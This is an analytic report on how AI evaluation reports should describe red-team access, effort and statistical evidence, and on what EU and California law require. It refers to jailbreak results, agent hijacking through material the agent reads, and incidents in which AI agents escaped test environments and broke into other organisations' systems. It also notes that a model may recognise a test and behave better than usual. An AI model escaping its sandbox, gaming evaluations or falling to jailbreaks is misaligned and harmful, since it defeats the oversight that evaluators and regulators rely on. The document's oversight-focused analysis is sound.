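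Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the payer from the evaluator, and they consider how to collect money and distribute it among qualified organisations. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Forum's 2025 report lists sustainable funding as an unsolved problem. In autumn 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still described outside evaluations as something a company opts into, or commissions and pays for, so pooled funding has not become normal practice.

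Anyone can look for flaws in a public product without an invitation or a fee. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends protections for responsible researchers who do so, rewards for the flaws they find, and a centre to pass their reports to every company affected. These researchers can choose their own tests and publish without the developer's approval, but they can't see an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards. A fund could not buy them that access unless the developer agreed.

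## What should a report say about a red team's access and effort?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations tried to get past the model's safeguards and that none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI outlines the criteria and the testers' access but doesn't state how many people took part, how long they worked or how many attacks they tried, so a reader can't tell how thorough the testing was.

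A report should say how many hours the red team spent, because the time can decide the result. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. If they had stopped after five, they would have had no universal jailbreak to report. The report should also say which version of the safeguards the team tested. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after UK AISI developed the jailbreak, and UK AISI could not verify how well the final ones worked.

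How much a red team's hours show depends on the harm being tested. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes needing about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse. Three hours without a successful jailbreak would therefore be weak evidence that a model's protections against biological misuse hold, but much stronger evidence for the other harms.

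Access may explain another difference in the Astra card. Many of OpenAI's red-teamers could see the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outside interfaces don't reveal. OpenAI's searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added defences against them. The internal teams may have used more computing power or counted less serious jailbreaks, which could also explain the difference.

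Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, 13 gave no information about testers' access and resources, and the other seven gave only minimal information. Twelve of the 20 gave some information about the testers' expertise.

### Three dimensions of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have.

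A red team may have no access to a model before release, or it may have black-box, grey-box or white-box access. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the outputs, which sometimes include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word, or the ability to train the model further on the testers' own data. With white-box access, testers can examine all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it as they like.

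Black-box testers may still get more than the public product, such as a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or permission to switch off the filters. Such a test could give better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill than a grey-box test with every safeguard on. A report therefore has to state both the kind of access and which safeguards were active.

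A developer can share information about its training data, the set-up of the released product, its own test results and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues define minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For test results, minimal disclosure could be only an assurance, such as OpenAI's statement to METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. Comprehensive disclosure would include full internal reports and red-team transcripts.

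Evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But over a longer period, the developer may change the model so much that the version tested is no longer the one it releases.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

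Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It refers to three standards that companies could use, but doesn't specify what testers should receive under each. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| Level | Standard in the Code | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
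|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Best practice" | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, the model's reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Mostly minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | "The state of the art" | Adds further training, output probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
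| AL3 | "More innovative" | Adds full white-box access | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the result |

These levels grade access alone, while the AI Assurance Levels grade a whole audit. Even AL1 is demanding. Evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be too short for AL1 however deep their access was. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could offer AL2 now. When they wrote, in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

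The mapping is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the Code, based on public information, and they warn that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" doesn't guarantee compliance. They describe AL2 as offering a longer period than AL1, but specify 20 days for both. No single level would describe a company that gives deep access to the model but very little information.

The access level of GPT-6 Astra's outside red-teaming is hard to determine. The four organisations used a testing interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI calls this "grey-box" access, which is consistent with the taxonomy. But AL2 includes everything in AL1, and OpenAI doesn't mention a helpful-only version, further training or 20 days of testing for these organisations, so a reader can't confirm even AL1.

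OpenAI has described access more fully elsewhere. For UK AISI's tests of its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI says it provided helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, the reasoning of its safety monitors, and the ability to switch off some protections.

### The rule of three

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing a conclusion about real use from a test:

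- Statistical sufficiency: the testers make enough attempts to detect a problem of the size that matters.
- Distributional validity: the attempts resemble what people will do with the released model.
- Structural generalisation: the model passes because it avoids the harm in general, and not because it has learned the wording of the test.

The first condition leads to a simple formula. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a share *p* of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

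(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, so a model with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass 300 attempts in a row about one time in 20.

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million similar requests |
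|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the clean result alone can't show it. Users can also try repeatedly. At a 1% failure rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its outside results, from the testing firm Gray Swan, which measured attempts to hijack AI agents through material they read. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

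A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one campaign, which Kaur counts as a single attempt. If each of Astra's four organisations ran one campaign, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the chance that the next comparable team would succeed. Near-identical prompts also count for less than independent ones. If 300 prompts come in groups of 25 variants, and results within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, they are equivalent to roughly 88 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

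The bound doesn't apply if real users differ from the testers. Suppose the testers pose only as novices, and the model always refuses novices but helps trained specialists half the time. If specialists send a fifth of all harmful requests, the model will help with 10% of harmful requests, or 100,000 in a million. More refused attempts by testers posing as novices would lower the calculated bound without making it more accurate.

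Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary chats, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tests resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

For the third condition, testers can use attacks that played no part in the model's training. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of Astra, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training.

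### Which claims a clean result supports

Kaur turns these calculations into a table that a developer could consult before a test. It shows how many independent clean attempts each claim requires, depending on how rare the harm is.

| Claim | Harm in 1 of 100 attempts | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a stated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
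| The odds shift 2 times towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model this bad would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift 10 times towards safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift 100 times towards safety | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to support every claim about harms that occur once in 100 attempts, but only the first two claims about harms that occur once in 1,000. Kaur takes 100,000 attempts as a practical limit, so for harms that occur once in 100,000 attempts, a test that finds none supports only an upper bound on their rate, and the developer needs other kinds of evidence.

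Here, odds "towards safety" only compare the failure rate at the top of the column with half that rate. After 458 clean attempts, the odds of a 0.5% rate against a 1% rate have risen tenfold. But a model with a 0.5% rate would still give dangerous biological help about once in 200 attempts, which could be unacceptable.

Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh a single failure needs similar caution, because it compares two reassuring results. At a 1% failure rate, 520 clean prompts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure in 520. But a model that failed 1% of the time would normally produce about five failures, so in this calculation a single failure also favours the safer model.

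Kaur proposes four reforms. Developers would register the harms, target failure rates, sampling plan and decision rules in advance. They would report the claim that a result supports, not only that they observed no harmful outputs. Independent bodies would keep held-out test prompts, and independent evaluators would judge whether a test's design could support the claim.

The second reform is probably the easiest, since developers already have the figures. In nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm. Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is wrong. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses per prompt. Readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, a figure closer to what users would experience.

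### A minimum label

Kaur's reporting template has 22 entries, many of them statistical, which is too many for most readers. A minimum label could combine its most important entries with the taxonomy's dimensions of access and the testers' expertise, which Staufer and colleagues also want reported. Here is how it would look for the four organisations that red-teamed GPT-6 Astra:

| Entry | GPT-6 Astra, private red-teaming organisations |
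|---|---|
| Harm tested | Cybersecurity; other areas not clearly stated |
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra; exact version, and whether it matches the released one, not stated |
| Safeguards | On, judging from the feedback about blocked requests |
| Access to the model | Grey-box, through a testing interface |
| Information shared | Familiarity with OpenAI's policies and safeguards from earlier work; documents not listed |
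| People and time | Four experienced organisations; number of people, hours and days not stated |
| Independent attempts | Not stated |
| What counted as success | A jailbreak that unlocks blocked behaviour and leaves the model able to do the task |
| Result and upper bound | No qualifying jailbreak; bound impossible to calculate |
| Same team's record on a model with known weaknesses | Earlier work for OpenAI; success rate not stated |

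A short version for non-specialists could read: "Four experienced outside teams with some inside access found no serious way past the safeguards. OpenAI has not published how many hours the teams worked or how many attempts they made."

The missing entries weaken OpenAI's prominent claim that Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it bases partly on internal and external jailbreak testing. For the external testing to support that comparison, readers would need to know that similar teams had tried about as hard on both models. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

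OpenAI is more careful about another clean result in the same card. Astra didn't try to attack two planted targets during difficult hacking exercises, and OpenAI warns that this doesn't show the model would respect every limit in real settings. It also accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. OpenAI could easily print a similar warning beside the red-team result.

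### Security risks and the problem with counting hours

Charnock and colleagues accept that deep access can be dangerous, because a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model and a leak could expose trade secrets or weaknesses in the safeguards. They recommend letting testers work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, with temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. They judge AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks.

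Incidents later in 2026 suggest that judgement was optimistic for tests of hacking. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside testers with reduced safeguards. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber filters to measure the models' underlying skill, while Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated. Confidentiality agreements protect a developer from its testers, but protecting everyone else from the model requires a secure test environment. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on the changes it had made to its test environment and the work that remained.

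These risks are a reason to limit who gets deep access, but a report can still state what access the testers had.

Hours are a poor measure of skill, since an expert may find in one hour what a novice would miss in a hundred. Computing time is similarly a poor measure of how effective an automated search was. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated jailbreak searches for GPT-5.6, and an estimated 200,000 for one measured part of its work on Astra. The Astra search wasn't necessarily weaker, because the estimate covers only part of the work and OpenAI says its automated attackers have become more efficient.

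Hours are more informative when the same team tests one model after another, because one team's skill probably changes less between tests than skill differs between unrelated teams. For example, the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN (2025).

Kaur proposes measuring a red team's skill directly with a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign by that team then shifts the odds ninefold towards safety, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. If the team broke 90% of both kinds, a failed campaign would not change the odds. These rates are illustrative, and the rate for acceptably safe models is hard to measure because it requires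 first establishing that a model is acceptably safe. The control can also overstate a team's skill if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than usual.

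## What does the law require AI evaluation reports to state?

The European Union requires developers to test their models, and companies that follow its official code of practice also send detailed reports to a regulator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and mention any outside evaluators. Neither requires developers to pre-register their evaluations or to include a design label for ordinary readers.

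### The AI Act and its code

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest testing duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable general models, whose misuse or failure could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, has applied since August 2025. It requires providers to evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't mention outside testers or a public report.

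The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security, contains most of the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. Until the EU has a formal technical standard, signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, although following it isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

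### What a Model Report contains

Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report has to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. It also has to include:

- the results of all relevant evaluations, with the tasks, the scoring method and the elicitation;
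- comparisons with human scores where applicable, and between model versions and test settings;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators received, unless the outside evaluators send their part directly to the AI Office.

This covers much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from the three developers' spring 2025 reports, including example questions and a full account of elicitation.

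Random samples are better evidence than examples picked by the developer, but five is a small sample. If one transcript in ten contained an obvious scoring mistake, five random transcripts would have a 41% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). The right to ask for more is therefore important, as long as the AI Office has staff with time to read them.

According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Office should get the report by the day of release, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A signatory that has sent the AI Office an interim report may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the release, but it can leave out the detailed account of the evaluations. The AI Office could therefore have the justification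 for up to three weeks after release without the documents needed to check it.

Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and log the date and reason for each change. Smaller companies may give less detail.

### When outsiders have to test the model

The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It doesn't specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. A testing group that accepted a fee would probably still qualify if it had many sources of income, but probably not if it relied on a single developer for its income.

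With two exceptions, signatories must have qualified evaluators of this kind test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing.

The first applies if the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but a signatory has little reason to search hard if failing to find an evaluator lets it release the model anyway.

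The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Suppose a developer wants to release a smaller version of an existing model and runs short benchmarks of its general ability and of the relevant dangerous skill. No outsider has to test the new model for that risk if three conditions hold: it scores at most negligibly higher than the existing model, the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, and the developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

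The comparison model may have had no outside testing. Any model already on the market when the Code came out can be used for the comparison, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer also runs the benchmarks used to decide whether the exception applies, but it must justify the comparison in the Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge it.

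The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why the developer chose those evaluators. If no outside evaluators were involved, the report must show which exception applied. The AI Office can therefore distinguish a company that looked for outside evaluators and found none from one that decided it didn't need any.

Some of the Code's rules protect outside tests from the developer. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without express permission. ARC Prize relies on its own agreements with companies to protect its hidden games. The Code would give the same kind of protection to every outside evaluator of a signatory's model.

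After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't delay or block publication of those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. This is far better for readers than the term in the OpenAI contract excerpt that made publication depend on the company's written approval. But the rules for testing before release contain no such limit.

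### Held-out data and pre-registration

The Code deals with held-out data only indirectly. Evaluations must have "internal validity", meaning their results are accurate under the test conditions. To show this, the Code suggests keeping test data out of training, for instance by respecting canary strings, which are unique markers that test authors put in their files so that developers can filter those files out. It also suggests using large enough samples and repeating runs. Developers must describe in a Model Report how they conducted each test, but they don't have to state separately who had seen the questions.

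The closest thing to pre-registration is the Safety and Security Framework, a signatory's general policy for assessing and managing risk. For each of the main risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, the Framework must define measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. The signatory also estimates when a future model will pass the next tier, and must record the date and reason for any later change.

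A dated Framework makes it harder to quietly move a threshold after a bad result, but it is much less specific than a registered test plan. It can define a dangerous level of skill without fixing the tasks, the prompts, the number of attempts or how to treat failed runs, so testers could still choose between several analyses after seeing the results.

The deadlines for approving a Framework are also loose, because they don't depend on when testing starts. A company must approve its Framework at least two weeks before release and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model of this kind. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, so a test that began six weeks before release could be finishing as the company approved its thresholds.

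### What the public can read

Almost all of this information goes to the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive material. The summary of a Model Report need only give a high-level description of the results and safeguards. If a model counts as similarly safe or safer, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

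For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't state how many hours the four private red-teaming organisations worked. If a signatory used those organisations as its independent evaluators under the Code, it would have to describe their access and resources to the AI Office, or have them do so, but the public summary could still leave out the hours.

The AI Office would have most of the facts needed to check a label on independence or access, but the Code has no process for passing those facts on to readers. There are good reasons to keep dangerous details and trade secrets confidential, and a regulator who sees everything can ask better questions than a member of the public who sees a summary.

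### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

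The first serious test came in the summer, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models, and had since sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she called outside testing an obligation under the AI Act. Her claim goes further than Article 55, which doesn't mention outside testing. The Code explicitly requires it, with two exceptions, but a company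 that hasn't signed the Code might argue that it can meet the Act's requirements in another way.

The Act's coverage of what happens during testing is also unclear. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), experts therefore doubt whether the Act applies to the incidents. A Commission official took the view that it does apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

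Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Its questions covered external testing, but nobody yet knows whether it would fine a company for a Model Report that described an evaluation poorly.

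Checking such reports takes skilled people. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires less information but makes it public. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Developers of frontier models must publish a "transparency report" with basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. The report must also summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results and describe the involvement of any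 third-party evaluators.

Legal summaries differ on who has to provide this second set of facts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says all frontier developers do, while the law firm ZwillGen says only large ones do, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The second reading looks more likely, because the wording quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) refers to assessments under "the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework", a policy document that large developers also have to publish.

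A developer can meet the requirement with an ordinary system card and may redact some material. The summaries of the law don't list pre-registration, held-out questions or testers' access among the required contents. A company that used no outside evaluators would have nothing to report about them. A company whose outside evaluators had three days with the public product could probably comply by naming them and briefly describing their role.

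An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the final law for lacking a robust requirement for outside verification. It argues that without one, the state may catch only fairly blatant violations.

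Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), but it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release.

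Many frameworks were already vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding because those industries have had decades to develop their methods, and the scores reflect written commitments rather than what companies do. But a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth only partly explains the low scores.

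### Rules for federal agencies

US federal agencies have separate duties as users and buyers of AI. According to Ho and colleagues, 2025 guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, in conditions that resemble real use. Agencies must also write an impact assessment and have an independent reviewer within the agency check it. This reviewer is less independent than the Code's outside evaluators, who can't depend on the developer for money or management.

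A 2024 memo on buying AI, which the government has since rescinded, went further on reporting. It required agencies to write contracts under which vendors would test their systems, including by red teaming, and give the agency the results. But the tests were meant to show whether a particular system suited a particular job. An agency could learn a lot about a chatbot for benefit claims without learning whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

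### Should the law require more?

Supporters of mandates argue that companies will otherwise report whatever suits them. ARI quotes a state-commissioned report on frontier AI, which says that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and cites tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. A common list of required facts would make reports easier to compare. It would also make omissions obvious, such as a company's failure to state how many hours its testers worked.

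Compulsory outside testing was arguably the most contentious part of the Code's drafting, according to the European think tank interface. Industry representatives opposed it, while interface argued that it would protect European citizens and help European AI companies innovate. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but not replace them. The Code's final version is compatible with that view because it requires both.

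Companies might treat any required list as a form to fill in. SB 53 is open to this because readers learn little from being told only that an outsider took part. The Code's more specific questions are harder to answer without giving useful information, since a company has to describe the evaluator's access and explain its choice of evaluator, but they also take more work to answer and check.

Another objection is that testing methods are too immature to write into law. If a 2025 law had required developers to publish SWE-bench Verified scores, they would now have to report a number that OpenAI considers misleading. The Code mostly avoids this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods without naming particular benchmarks, and its drafters asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years. However, a developer and a regulator can disagree about which methods are state of the art.

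This second objection is much stronger against rules on how to test than against rules on what to report. Whichever method it used, a developer can state who ran a test, how long they had, who had seen the questions and when it set the pass mark. These facts will still be useful when today's benchmarks are obsolete, and most reveal nothing dangerous. Publishing a short list of them would add little work for a company that already prepares a Model Report.

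The table shows how far the current rules are from such a list.

| Design feature | EU Code: Model Report to the AI Office | EU Code: public summary | California's SB 53: public transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Not required; a separate, dated Framework sets risk tiers | Not required | Not required; large developers publish a general framework |
| Held-out data | No separate statement required; keeping test data out of training is one way to show validity | Not required | Not among the listed contents |
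| Independent testing | Available outside reports, with reasons for the choice of evaluator or for having none | Not specifically required | Involvement of any third-party evaluators |
| Red-team access | Access and resources given to internal and outside evaluators | Not specifically required | Not among the listed contents |

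## Did checklists and trial registration improve medical research?

Since the 1990s, medical journals have asked authors to report how they ran their trials, and since 2005 leading journals have had a rule against publishing unregistered trials. Asking for checklists did little on its own, but papers improved in a small experiment in which an expert checked them. Most trials in the leading journals eventually had a registration number, but many researchers registered late, and papers often left out planned results or added unplanned ones.

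### What CONSORT asks for

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients get the treatment being tested, so the groups should otherwise be alike. This can go wrong in ways that a reader cannot see. If the doctor enrolling patients knows the next one will get the new drug, the doctor may hold back someone who looks too ill for it. Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding each assignment until the patient has joined. Blinding keeps patients, doctors or the people measuring the results from knowing who got which treatment, so their hopes can't affect what they record.

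CONSORT, the checklist for reports of randomised trials, grew out of two proposals from 1994. Authors who follow it explain precisely how they produced the random sequence, how they concealed it and who was blinded. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a request to authors who had only called their trial "double-blind" to say exactly who was blinded, for instance that patients and doctors knew the treatment but the people assessing and analysing the results did not.

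Hopewell and colleagues began the 2025 revision by collecting published comments on the previous version and research on bias in trials. They surveyed 317 people, mostly statisticians and other specialists in research methods, over three rounds, then discussed the answers with 30 invited experts. The new version adds seven items, including ones on access to data and code, authors' conflicts of interest, how the researchers looked for harms, and how they delivered the treatment in practice. In an AI report, the nearest equivalent to the item on delivery would be a record of the prompts, tools and safeguards used during each run.

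The revision also requires authors to report more about their plans, including where readers can find the statistical analysis plan as well as the protocol. They must list important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give reasons. PREP-Eval has a similar rule for AI evaluations.

### Journals that endorsed CONSORT

Most of the evidence on CONSORT comes from comparing journals that endorse it with journals that don't. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations, which covered 16,604 trials. The review used 27 measures of complete reporting: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details of blinding and a total score. Trials in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, and five of these differences were significant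 at the reviewers' strict 1% level.

The largest significant gap was in the reporting of allocation concealment. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of trials elsewhere did so, about 54% of trials in endorsing journals would. The ratio was about 1.6 both for explaining the number of patients and for explaining the random sequence. Endorsement made no difference to descriptions of the treatment, which authors presumably include without a reminder.

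None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so these figures don't show that endorsement caused the improvement. A journal with careful editors may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to publish complete reports. The typical measure was also based on only about six evaluations, many of low or unclear quality.

However, the comparison may understate how much a well-enforced checklist could improve reporting. A journal counted as endorsing CONSORT if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended the checklist in its instructions or required authors to submit one. Turner and colleagues could not find out which journals checked what they received. Three of the five authors led CONSORT and a fourth was on its research staff, but they were open about the weakness of the evidence and concluded that reporting was still inadequate even in journals that endorsed CONSORT.

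### A randomised test of a mandatory checklist

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, ran the kind of experiment that the Cochrane review lacked. In this trial, called IICARus, they tested ARRIVE, the 2010 guidelines for reporting animal research, at the large open-access journal PLOS ONE. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015 into two groups.

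In one group, authors received an email saying that their paper could not advance until they completed an ARRIVE checklist and gave the page where they covered each item. The other group went through the journal's usual process. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the experiment. The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors scored each one twice without knowing which group it was in.

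| What the paper reported | Usual process (340 papers) | Checklist requested (332 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 ARRIVE items | 0% | 0% |
| Share of relevant items, median | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Animals' living conditions, such as light and food | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| How the researchers chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Whether they assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether they assessed results blind | 18.8% | 19.2% |

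After Hair and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, reporting improved significantly on only one of the 38 items, living conditions. The trial's main outcome, full compliance with every item, was so demanding that even a useful checklist might not have achieved it. The individual items are a fairer test, but they also show little change. The increase in reports of random assignment is encouraging, but the team had not planned to examine it separately and did not test it for significance.

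The request went to randomly chosen authors, so the comparison shows its effect. But the request was weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. If authors ignored the email and one reminder, the journal sent their paper to review anyway. This happened with 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the group that got the request. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so a paper could proceed even if its checklist wrongly said that page 6 described blinding.

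Papers do not always match their checklists. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018. In 18 of them, the authors said they had followed ARRIVE, but none of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three papers included completed checklists, but these omitted some important information about the animals' health and welfare or marked it "not relevant".

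### Who checks the checklist?

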